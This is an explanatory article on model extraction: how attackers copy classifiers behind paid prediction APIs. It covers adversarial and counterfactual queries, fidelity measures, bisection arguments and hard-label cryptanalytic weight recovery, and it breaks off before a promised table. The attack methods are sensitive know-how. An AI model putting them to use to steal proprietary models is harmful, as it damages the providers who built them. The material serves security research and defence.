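# Adversarial examples as queries for model extraction: how they work and how much fidelity they add per query

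## What is model extraction, and what does fidelity measure?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model (the victim) by an attacker who can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot look inside it. The attacker uses those answers to train a second model, the substitute (many papers say "surrogate"), which ideally behaves like the victim. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, are the most common target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, 47 of which deal with image classifiers.

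The attacker's main decision is which inputs to send. Some attacks send adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to change a classifier's prediction. The attacker hopes to learn the victim model's behaviour with fewer queries than ordinary inputs would require. Whether this works depends partly on what counts as a good copy, and researchers use several measures that can give quite different results for the same pair of models.

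### The victim behind a prediction service

Model extraction usually targets a model hosted on a cloud platform. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others let customers train a model on the provider's machines or use a ready-made one. Customers reach the model through a programming interface, typically for a fee per query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that such interfaces accept inputs and return outputs without revealing the model's architecture or parameters.

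Services differ in what they return for each query. A hard label is only the name of the predicted class. A soft label gives a probability for every class, for example 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% dog for a picture. Some services return something in between, such as the top class with its score.

Attackers can need far fewer queries with soft labels than with hard labels. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* with logistic regression, a simple two-class model that computes the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)) from an input x with d features. The formula rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each soft label gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown d weights in w and constant β. With high probability, d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all of them. The researchers also attacked models they had trained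 in their own accounts on Amazon's service. There, they used 650 queries to copy a digit classifier, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. With hard labels only, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, including neural networks.

Such algebra rarely works on deep neural networks. The attacker instead uses the victim model to label inputs, then trains the substitute on those labels in the usual way. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the general procedure as follows.

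1. The attacker gathers a small set of seed inputs, usually real ones: for a digit classifier, perhaps ten pictures of each digit.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and records the labels.
3. The attacker picks an architecture for the substitute and trains it on these labelled inputs.
4. Using the substitute as it then stands, the attacker makes new inputs, sends them to the victim, adds the answers to the training set and trains again.
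5. The fourth step repeats until the queries run out.

A natural query is a real input that the attacker sends unaltered, and a synthetic query is one that the attacker has altered or generated. An adversarial query is a synthetic query consisting of an adversarial example that the attacker makes against the substitute and then sends to the victim for its label. The attacker needs the substitute to make these examples because they can inspect it freely, which they can't do with the victim.

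### Why the number of queries matters

An attacker has to choose which inputs to send, because there are too many to send them all and store the answers in a table. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an input with M components, each taking one of K values, has K^M possible settings. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256^784 possible settings, a number 1,889 digits long. Every practical attack therefore works from a tiny sample, and the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send, fixes the size of that sample.

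Juuti and colleagues give three reasons for an attacker to limit the number of queries: their price, the risk of detection and the shortage of suitable natural inputs. Price was probably the weakest reason when these attacks first appeared. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2016 that Google charged a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 100,000 queries cost $50. Detection is harder to avoid by spending more, since a provider can notice a long run of unusual queries from one customer.

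The shortage of inputs affects some attackers more than others. Someone who wants to label a large collection of pictures without paying for it already has inputs, but an attacker without such a collection has to invent them. Arbitrary inputs work poorly. When Papernot and colleagues queried the victim with random Gaussian noise, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the victim was built for.

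Query budgets range widely. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most experiments on image classifiers used fewer than 50,000 queries, often no more than one per item in the victim's training set. Attacks that used no real images usually needed millions.

### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Suppose a bank's classifier takes two numbers, an applicant's income and existing debt, and returns "approve" or "refuse". Each applicant can be plotted as a point, with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis. The classifier divides the plot into an approving region and a refusing region, and the line between them is its decision boundary. An image classifier does the same in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, where the boundary is a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

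If an applicant is just inside the refusing region, changing the income figure by a few dollars moves the point over the line and flips the answer, although the applicant's ability to repay hasn't really changed. The shifted point is an adversarial example. If V(x) is the class that the victim predicts on input x, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that V(x + δ) ≠ V(x). Attacks usually cap the size of the change, and this cap is the perturbation budget, ε. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the effect with two photographs that both look to a person like the same stop sign, but one has been precisely altered so that a neural network classifies it as a yield sign.

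The substitute's boundary is a second line on the bank's sheet of paper, close to the first in some places and far from it in others. The two models disagree on exactly the points between the lines. An adversarial example transfers if pushing a point across the substitute's line also takes it across the victim's. If the point lands between the lines, only the substitute's answer changes.

### Three measures of a copy

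Let S(x) be the class that the substitute predicts, and let y be the correct class. Over N evaluation inputs, the standard definitions, which Oliynyk and colleagues collect, are these:

- Task accuracy = (number of inputs with S(x) = y) / N
- Fidelity = (number of inputs with S(x) = V(x)) / N
- Transferability = (number of adversarial examples x′ with V(x′) ≠ V(x)) / N, where x′ is an altered version of x that has already changed the substitute's prediction

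Fidelity, also called agreement, doesn't depend on the correct answer, so an attacker can measure it on unlabelled inputs, though this takes more queries. Task accuracy doesn't compare the extracted model with the victim, so Oliynyk and colleagues warn that it means little unless the paper also reports the victim's accuracy. Transferability depends on how the adversarial examples are made. Larger perturbations generally transfer more easily, and the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed used maximum perturbations from 0.01 to 0.9, which is one reason few published attacks are directly comparable.

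Substitutes with the same accuracy can differ widely in fidelity. For example, if the victim is right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs and the substitute on 880, the victim makes 100 errors and the substitute 120. If they never err on the same input, they disagree on 220 inputs, and fidelity is 78%. If the substitute instead copies all 100 of the victim's errors, including the wrong class, they disagree only on the substitute's other 20 errors, and fidelity is 98%. With more than two classes, the substitute can also err on the same 100 inputs as the victim but pick a different wrong class each time, which gives a fidelity of 88%.

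If the victim has accuracy a and the substitute has accuracy b, fidelity on the same inputs lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |a − b|. The range narrows as the victim improves. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied a victim that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary substitute trained on 4,000 queries reached 86.51% accuracy and 87.37% fidelity. The two accuracies alone limit fidelity to between about 82% and 91%. For a very good victim, then, fidelity on a normal test set adds little to what accuracy already shows, and a real test of the copy requires other inputs.

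### Fidelity on which inputs?

In the bank example, the evaluator can change the measured fidelity without changing either model, by choosing where to place the points on the sheet of paper. Fidelity is near 100% if the points are far from both lines and much lower if they are crowded around them. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without a description of the evaluation inputs.

Fidelity is usually measured on a held-out test set of real inputs on which neither model has trained. This estimates how often a customer would notice a difference between the victim and the copy. Tramèr and colleagues added a second measure, over inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space, and found that 10,000 points were enough for a stable estimate. This is a sensible check on the full range of behaviour for a model with a few numerical features, but an odd one for image models, because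 nearly all random images look like television static, which no customer would send.

Evaluators can also measure agreement on inputs near the decision boundary, most often adversarial examples made from the test set. Agreement on these inputs shows whether the substitute's boundary is in the same place as the target's. Real inputs far from the boundary can fail to show this, because the two models may agree on them even if their boundaries differ.

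Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity on three kinds of input using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They repeatedly trained substitutes on the same labelled data, varying only the random choices made in training, and compared them with a victim whose test accuracy was about 90%. Fidelity was 93.4% on the test set, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on uniform random inputs. The adversarial examples came from a single-step attack on the victim with a perturbation budget of 25/255, and a different attack could well change the 67.1% figure. Even so, judging by test-set fidelity alone would badly overestimate how alike the models were. The gap also bears on how closely a substitute trained this way can match its victim.

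### Accuracy and fidelity as goals

The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier without the cost of building one, so task accuracy matters, and it is even better if the copy is right where the victim is wrong. An attacker doing reconnaissance studies the copy to prepare a later attack on the victim, so each of the victim's errors that the copy corrects makes it less useful.

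They rank the possible aims by difficulty. Exact recovery of the weights is out of reach for many networks, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The hardest aim that queries could achieve is functional equivalence, where S(x) = V(x) for every possible input. In fidelity extraction, the attacker instead tries to maximise the probability that S(x) = V(x) when x is drawn from a chosen distribution D. Task accuracy extraction is the easiest, since the copy need not reproduce the victim's mistakes.

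For an imperfect victim, the last two aims conflict. In the worked example, the substitute with 78% fidelity is 88% accurate, which may be enough for a thief, but it reproduces none of the victim's 100 errors. An attacker who examined it for weaknesses would find 120 errors, none of which the victim makes. Papernot and colleagues designed their substitute for this second kind of attacker. They wanted it to approximate the victim's decision boundaries with few queries, and said they were not trying to maximise its accuracy. They then used the substitute to make adversarial examples, and a classifier they had trained through the online service MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them.

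When extraction is reconnaissance for a later attack, the choice of D also depends on that attack. An attacker who plans to use adversarial examples needs the copy to agree with the victim on perturbed inputs. For membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data, the copy must agree on natural data, including outliers. Membership inference also benefits if the copy reproduces the victim's confidence, which label-matching fidelity does not measure.

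## Why should a query near the decision boundary tell the attacker more?

A hard label carries very little information, especially when the attacker could have guessed it. Most inputs lie well away from any decision boundary, where even a mediocre substitute usually gives the same label as the victim. Labels near the boundary are harder to guess, so the attacker learns more from them. For very simple models, we can calculate exactly how much more, and the same calculation shows what the attacker must already know to gain this advantage.

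### Finding a threshold

Suppose the bank's classifier looks only at income, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and approves everyone above some threshold. To find the threshold to within 0.001, the attacker could query 999 evenly spaced incomes, from 0.001 to 0.999. The threshold must lie between the highest income that the bank refuses and the lowest that it approves. Only those two answers matter, because the attacker could infer the other 997 from them.

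Bisection avoids this waste. The attacker first queries 0.5. If the bank refuses, the threshold is higher and the next query is 0.75. If it approves, the next query is 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1,024, just under 0.001. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes 20 queries by bisection and about a million on a grid. In the original problem, no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than ten queries, because a two-class hard label carries at most one bit and singling out one of 1,000 intervals takes about ten bits.

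Nearness to the boundary is an imperfect proxy for how uncertain the attacker is about a query's answer. The first bisection query may be far from the threshold, but it is useful because the attacker has no idea what the answer will be. Later queries fall close to the threshold because the remaining uncertainty is there. Even a query very close to the threshold can be worthless if the attacker already has answers for closer points on both sides.

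### From a threshold to a hyperplane

A linear classifier with d features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Its boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. The attacker can bisect here too, by taking one input that the victim approves and one that it refuses, then querying points on the line between them to locate one boundary point precisely enough. Unless they happen to line up badly, d such points determine the hyperplane, so the attacker needs about d bisections, each taking a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε). Here ε is the share of inputs on which the copy may still disagree with the victim, not the perturbation budget.

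The formal results come from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model thief also chooses which inputs to have labelled. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner that receives random labelled examples of a linear classifier needs about d/ε of them, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. A learner that chooses its own examples needs about d·log(1/ε), provided that the inputs follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. With 100 features and a permitted error of 1%, that is 10,000 examples against about 660 (using base-2 logarithms). At 0.1%, it is 100,000 against about 1,000. The omitted constants could change any of these figures several-fold,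 but the gap widens as the permitted error shrinks.

Active learners often have to choose from a pool of real examples, partly because a human annotator would struggle to label invented ones. A prediction service labels any input it receives, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat extraction as "query synthesis", in which the learner can make up its own inputs. They found that about 900 queries, or $0.09 at the price they list for Amazon, were enough to extract most linear classifiers from hard labels alone. Their attacks did better than the method of Lowd and Meek (2005), which security researchers had used widely.

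They also tested a modified version of adaptive retraining, a method Tramèr and colleagues had proposed earlier that uses each new version of the substitute to choose the next queries. The modified version extracted kernel support vector machines, which are classifiers that can have curved boundaries, 5 to 224 times more efficiently. For decision trees, it was only about as efficient as existing attacks, but it didn't need the extra information that those attacks require.

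Bisection has two weaknesses that matter when the victim's answers are noisy or its decision boundary is complicated. First, it needs reliable answers, because one wrong label can send the search into the half that doesn't contain the threshold. When the provider randomised some of its answers, the cost of extracting a linear classifier rose from $0.09 to $3.65, though the attack still worked. Second, bisection needs two inputs with different labels to start from. Suppose the bank's classifier also refuses a small pocket of applicants in the middle of the approving region, and the pocket covers 0.1% of the plot. Random queries take about 1,000 attempts on average to hit it, and until one does, the attacker has no reason to search there. Linear classifiers have no such pockets, but a deep network may have many, and none of the results above covers deep networks.

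### Only disagreements correct the substitute

A second argument for querying near the boundary applies to any kind of model. A query reveals an error in the substitute only if S(x) ≠ V(x). If the substitute has 90% fidelity on the test set, the attacker can expect about 100 corrections from 1,000 random queries similar to the test data. At 98% fidelity the number falls to about 20, so random queries reveal fewer errors as the substitute improves.

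The two models disagree on inputs that lie between their decision boundaries. If the substitute is roughly right, these inputs form a thin strip, and a query near the substitute's boundary is more likely to land in it than a random query. Jagielski and colleagues' fidelity measurements on Fashion-MNIST give a rough idea of the difference. The models agreed on 93.4% of test images, which is 66 disagreements per 1,000 queries, and on 67.1% of adversarial examples, which is 329 disagreements, or about five times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because those adversarial examples came from an attack on the victim itself.

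The same experiment shows that the number of disagreements alone doesn't determine how useful a set of queries is. The models agreed on only 60.2% of uniform random inputs, so random noise would produce 398 corrections per 1,000 queries, more than the adversarial examples. But Papernot and colleagues found that substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. A correction helps only if it carries over to the inputs the attacker wants the copy to match, and what a model learns about noise seems to have little bearing on pictures of clothes. Adversarial examples have the advantage of staying close to real inputs.

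This argument implies that an attacker who is trying to improve a copy wants some adversarial examples to fail. Suppose both models label a picture "shirt", and the attacker alters it until the substitute labels it "coat". If the victim also answers "coat", the example has transferred, and the answer agrees with what the substitute already predicted. If the victim still answers "shirt", the attack has failed but has exposed an error in the substitute. With two classes, and starting inputs on which the models agree, the share of adversarial queries that correct the substitute is one minus the transfer rate. With more classes, the victim may also answer "dress", which counts as a transfer but still corrects the substitute.

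A query that confirms the substitute's prediction also has some value. When an example transfers, the attacker learns that the victim's boundary passes somewhere between the original picture and the altered one, which the substitute had only predicted. Training on the confirmed pair can also keep the substitute from later drifting away from a correct answer. The disagreement argument is therefore best read as a reason to expect more from queries near the boundary, but it doesn't establish how much more.

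### The hyperplane argument in CloudLeak

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) train a substitute on adversarial examples labelled by commercial image services. They give a different justification for their attack, supposing that victim and substitute are both linear classifiers with p input features and two classes. If all the queried points lie on the decision boundary and there are more than p of them, the attacker can recover the boundary exactly, because it is the hyperplane that contains them all. Random points would fall on both sides of the boundary, and the attacker would need many more.

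This geometric argument is correct as long as the points determine a single hyperplane. But the attack makes its adversarial examples on the substitute, and the victim only labels them. The examples can be close to the substitute's boundary, but whether they are close to the victim's depends on how similar the two boundaries already are, and making them similar is the purpose of the attack. If the attacker drew a hyperplane through p points on the substitute's hyperplane, the result would be the substitute's hyperplane again.

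The victim's labels don't solve this problem, because a single hard label shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away the boundary is. To show that a point is close to the boundary, the attacker needs a second point nearby with a different label. Finding such a pair by bisection takes about ten queries in the bank example.

Soft labels can reveal when a point is near the boundary, since its score in a two-class model will be near 50%. But an attacker who gets soft labels from a linear model doesn't need boundary points. Tramèr and colleagues showed that d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for every weight in logistic regression. The hyperplane argument is therefore no help here, and it assumes too much when the attacker gets only hard labels.

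The argument also can't explain how *CloudLeak* works with so few queries. Its substitute takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 input values, so by that argument, the attacker would need more than 150,000 boundary points. Yu and colleagues report that their attack uses about 3,000 queries. One likely reason so few are enough is that the substitute starts from a network already trained on other images, and the attacker retrains only its last few layers.

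A better argument for querying near the substitute's boundary comes from bisection. Suppose the bank's real threshold is 0.7, and the attacker knows only that it refuses an income of 0 and approves an income of 1. A substitute that places its threshold midway between the nearest refused and approved incomes will put it at 0.5. The attacker queries that point and the bank refuses, so retraining moves the threshold to 0.75. The bank approves there, and retraining moves the threshold to 0.625. These are the same queries as in bisection. They work, even though none of them lies on the victim's boundary, because the attacker is least sure of the answer at the substitute's boundary.

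The analogy to bisection is weaker when the model has more features. The substitute's boundary is then a surface that may be nearly right in one region and badly wrong in another, and correcting it in one place may not improve the rest. Training a deep network also doesn't reliably place the boundary midway between points with opposite labels. It takes experiments to find out whether adversarial queries keep any of bisection's advantage for such models.

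### When the provider supplies the boundary point

Some providers voluntarily reveal points near the victim's boundary. A bank that refuses a loan may want to explain why, and one popular way is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input that would have had a different outcome. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her salary had been $500 higher. Transparency rules, such as those in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, give providers a reason to offer some kind of explanation.

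A counterfactual explanation is mathematically similar to an adversarial example, but the provider computes it on the victim model, so the attacker doesn't have to guess where the decision boundary is. Each request also gives the attacker two labelled points, one on each side of the boundary.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested how much this helps. The victims were small neural networks trained on three sets of personal records: US census data labelled by income (Adult Income), Florida criminal records labelled by reoffending (COMPAS), and Taiwanese credit card accounts labelled by default (Default Credit). The attacker sent real records from the same source and trained a substitute on the records, the counterfactuals and the victim's answers. A baseline substitute received no counterfactuals but had labels for every record the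 attacker held. The ranges below cover attackers who did or didn't know the victim's architecture, and explanations that did or didn't draw on the training data.

| Data | Fidelity with 250 queries | Fidelity with 1,000 queries | Fidelity of the baseline (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91.8–92.4% | 94.2–94.9% | 81.3% (8,059) |
| COMPAS | 89.6–91.3% | 92.4–93.9% | 71.4% or 85.0% (1,192) |
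| Default Credit | 97.5–98.0% | 98.0–98.6% | 88.5% (4,948) |

The differences are large, but the baseline looks weak. Its task accuracy on the census data was 76.06%, and about 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model could score about as well by predicting the same label for everyone. Counterfactuals may have helped partly by balancing the classes, since each record is paired with one that has the opposite label. A label-only attacker could get some of that benefit by choosing a balanced set of records. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from being near the boundary.

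It does show that the starting points matter. When the attacker knew only how each census attribute was distributed on its own, 1,000 queries still gave about 93% fidelity. When the attacker drew records uniformly from the whole input space, many of them unrealistic, fidelity was only about 84–86%. These attackers also received a counterfactual for every query, but often for parts of the boundary that few real people are near.

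### Boundary shift

Training on a distant input together with a counterfactual just across the boundary can also shift the substitute's boundary away from the target's. If the bank's threshold is 0.7 and the attacker queries an income of 0.2, the bank refuses and returns 0.71 as the nearest income it would approve. A substitute that sets its threshold midway between the two points, at 0.455, would approve everyone between 0.455 and 0.7, all of whom the bank refuses.

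Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) call this decision boundary shift. More queries reduce it, but *DualCF* reduces it with fewer by sending the counterfactual back and asking for its own counterfactual. In the example, the bank might answer 0.69, the nearest income it would refuse. The midpoint of 0.69 and 0.71 is 0.7, so a substitute trained on this pair has the right threshold. The attacker has to request a second explanation to get the pair.

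For a linear classifier, one such pair is enough to copy the model perfectly, however many features it has. If the provider always returns the closest counterfactual at the same level of confidence, the two points lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the boundary. Their midpoint is on the boundary and the line joining them is perpendicular to it, so the pair determines the hyperplane. This takes far fewer queries than the d·log(1/ε) a hard-label attacker needs, because each query returns d numbers instead of a single bit. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to nonlinear models.

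The evidence comes from experiments on two artificial datasets and three real ones, averaged over 100 runs. Training on pairs of counterfactuals gave the highest fidelity when there were few queries, and its results generally varied less from run to run. As the number of queries grew, the gaps between all the methods narrowed, including the gap to substitutes trained on ordinary labelled inputs. A large number of queries seems to make up for choosing them poorly, at least on small tabular problems.

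The same kind of distortion could affect adversarial queries, because the substitute is trained on real pictures far from the boundary and altered pictures just across it, which is a similar imbalance of distances. The effect may be weaker because the attacker doesn't know that the altered pictures are close to the victim's boundary.

### Exact copies of decision trees

Decision trees, unlike neural networks, allow a guarantee that the attack will find the boundary exactly. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether debt is above 0.4, which divides the bank's plot into rectangles. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses counterfactuals to find the dividing lines. If the applicant at the centre of the plot has income 0.5 and debt 0.5, and the nearest different outcome is at income 0.5 and debt 0.4, the victim must have a dividing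 line at a debt of 0.4. The attack cuts the plot there and repeats the process in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, every applicant in it gets the same outcome, and the attack moves on to another part.

When the attack finishes, the copy agrees with the victim on every possible input, whether the victim is a single tree or a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Khouna and colleagues also compare the number of queries the attack makes with the number an attacker who already knew the tree would need to verify it. Their formula gives a ratio of at most about 3.4 for two features with five dividing values each, but the ratio can reach about 97 for ten features with one dividing value each. They prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the input space can improve on this worst case.

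The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The provider must return the closest possible counterfactual, whereas common tools return one that is only close, and must search within a region the attacker specifies. Under these assumptions, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries to copy a tree exactly than an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues, which relied on the provider revealing which branch of the tree each input reached.

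Another result from Khouna and colleagues complicates the case for boundary points. When they ran the attacks from Aïvodji and colleagues and from *DualCF* against trees and forests, approximate counterfactuals gave better fidelity than the closest possible ones. They attribute this to greater variety, since the approximate counterfactuals were more spread out and didn't always lie next to a boundary. An attack that analyzes each point individually can exploit its exact position, but a substitute trained in the ordinary way may gain more from examples that cover more of the input space.

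### Recovering a network's weights from its boundary

Attackers who receive only hard labels can still find the victim's decision boundary by searching for it. Cryptographers using this approach have shown that, for some networks, the boundary contains enough information to recover almost all of the parameters.

These attacks target networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the whole network behaves like a linear model, so its decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches. The attacker can't see the neuron but can find the bend by following the boundary using hard labels.

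At each bend, some neuron's weighted sum is zero. Enough bends from the same neuron determine the surface on which it switches, much as d points determine a hyperplane. That gives the neuron's weights up to an unknown scale and sign. The scale doesn't affect the labels, since a later layer can compensate for it, but the attacker has to work out the sign, meaning the side of the surface on which the neuron is active. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs and treat the second layer in the same way. *CloudLeak* uses the same geometric argument, but here the points really are on the victim's boundary.

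*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first attack that in theory copies a ReLU network exactly from hard labels. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), the attack works only on two-class networks, and Chen and colleagues could test it only on networks with up to four hidden neurons because it tries every combination of neuron signs. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations. Carlini and colleagues replaced this search with a statistical test. They start at a point on the decision boundary where a neuron switches between active and inactive, then measure how far they can move along the boundary in each direction before a neuron in a later layer switches. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where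 the first neuron is active, so a majority vote over many such points gives the sign.

The method recovered the weights of a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, to about 18 bits of precision or better, and got all the signs right. The network was only 52% accurate because plain fully connected networks do poorly on photographs.

The demonstration also took several shortcuts that a real attacker couldn't. When attacking each layer, Carlini and colleagues assumed that they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They calculated the direction of the boundary from the victim's weights, but an attacker would have to estimate it with queries. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, and estimated that a simple implementation of this step would take weeks of computing. Their result supports each part of the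 method but doesn't show that the parts work together on a victim model the attacker can't inspect.

The claim that the attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't grow exponentially with network size, has since come into question too. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) examines neurons that almost never switch. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but one that is almost always on affects every later layer while producing hardly any bends from which to recover its weights. In trained networks, the number of queries needed to observe some neurons switching grew exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring the missing weights from bends that neurons in the next layer cause. The copy then matches the victim as long as the rarely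 switching neurons are in their usual state, which is nearly always.

Work published in 2026 has removed some of the other shortcuts. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) groups bends several orders of magnitude faster and extends the attack to a small convolutional network, the type more commonly used for images. *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers the signs more accurately. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) recovers most signs from about 50 bends per neuron that the attacker has already collected, so it usually needs no further queries.

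With that last improvement, they ran what they believe is the first complete attack on trained deep networks to use only hard labels. The victims classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, so at most 96 hidden neurons, compared with 832 in the demonstration with shortcuts. The copies agreed with the victims on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random Gaussian noise, so the figure isn't directly comparable with fidelity on a normal test set.

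Even this attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can send any real numbers as inputs, and that the victim is a fully connected ReLU network running at high numerical precision. An image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would violate the assumption about inputs.

The number of queries is also an obstacle. Locating one boundary point to full 64-bit precision takes about 50 bisection queries, and finding a bend takes more. Carlini and colleagues assumed about a million bends in their estimate for the grouping step, which implies at least 50 million queries for their CIFAR-10 network. Most of the image classifier experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed used fewer than 50,000. With so few queries, an attacker can't locate the victim's boundary precisely at many points and has to use the substitute to estimate where it is.

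## How are adversarial queries made when the victim's gradients are hidden?

Attackers usually push an input across a decision boundary by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss measures how badly the classifier's output fits a given label, and its gradient shows, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, which the provider keeps secret. An attacker who gets soft labels could estimate the victim's gradient by brightening one pixel at a time, but this takes 784 extra queries for one picture of 28 by 28 pixels. This method rarely works with hard labels, because such a small change almost never alters the predicted class.

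The attacker can instead calculate gradients on the substitute and query the victim only for labels. Choosing where to query then takes computing time but no queries. Papernot and colleagues introduced this approach, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*SCME*, 2023) credit them with the first use of adversarial examples as extraction queries.

### One round of the loop

The attack repeats the usual cycle of labelling, training and querying. In each round, the attacker retrains the substitute from scratch and makes new queries by moving every labelled input one step.

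Papernot and colleagues call the step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of gradients for all of a network's outputs. In the form that Juuti and colleagues give, it is:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓL(x, V(x)))

Here L(x, c) is the substitute's loss on input x for class c, V(x) is the victim's label for x, and λ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient gets lighter or darker by exactly λ. A small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. If no pixel may change by more than λ, g·δ is largest when every pixel moves by λ in the direction that raises the loss.

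Suppose the substitute's approval score rises with income and falls with debt, and the bank has refused an applicant with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.50. With λ = 0.1, the step raises income to 0.55 and lowers debt to 0.40. If the substitute would approve an applicant with these values, the attacker has an adversarial example, and the bank's answer shows whether it transfers.

The formula is identical to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard one-step attack, with λ as the perturbation budget. Because the step has a fixed length, it can stop short of the substitute's boundary or go well past it, so some of these queries aren't strictly adversarial examples. Later extraction attacks often replace FGSM with methods that take many small steps, such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

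### The attack on MetaMind

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier that MetaMind's service had trained for them on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The service reported an accuracy of 94.97%. One attack started from 150 MNIST test images, and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds with λ = 0.1 (where black is 0 and white is 1), the substitutes were 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, respectively.

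The researchers then used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to make adversarial examples from test images. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of those made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. These rates depend heavily on ε. On a victim the researchers trained themselves, the rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

The aim here was transferability, which is a looser goal than fidelity. A substitute that is 67% accurate can agree with a 95% accurate victim on at most about 72% of the same inputs, yet its adversarial examples transferred almost as often as those of the better substitute. Papernot and colleagues also found no strong link between accuracy and transferability on traffic signs.

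A high transfer rate also doesn't show that the substitute copied the victim through its queries, because models trained independently for the same task often share weaknesses. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five neural networks on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. With ε = 0.3, at least 49% of the adversarial examples made against one network fooled each of the others, although none was trained on another's outputs. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, trained a substitute on 100 labelled digits without querying the victim. With up to a fifth of the pixels altered, 78% of their adversarial examples made the victim predict the chosen wrong digit. The MetaMind result therefore shows that the attack works, but not how much the adversarial queries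 contributed.

### How the number of queries grows

Each input produces one new input per round, so the training set doubles each round. Starting with n seeds, the attacker has used n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 natural inputs as seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten, including 51,200 in the tenth round. All the queries except the original 100 use synthetic inputs.

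Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow limit this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a random sample from a list of any length. The attacker lets the training set double for the first σ rounds, then moves only κ randomly chosen inputs in each later round. The sample starts as the first κ inputs on the list. Each later input may replace a random member of the sample, with a probability that shrinks down the list so that every input is equally likely to be chosen.

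The total is n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With 100 seeds (n), three rounds of doubling (σ) and 400 new queries (κ) in each of the next seven rounds (ρ − σ), this comes to 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. Doubling in all ten rounds would take 102,400. The table shows the fidelity of neural-network substitutes on the MNIST test set, with the reported query totals for ten rounds.
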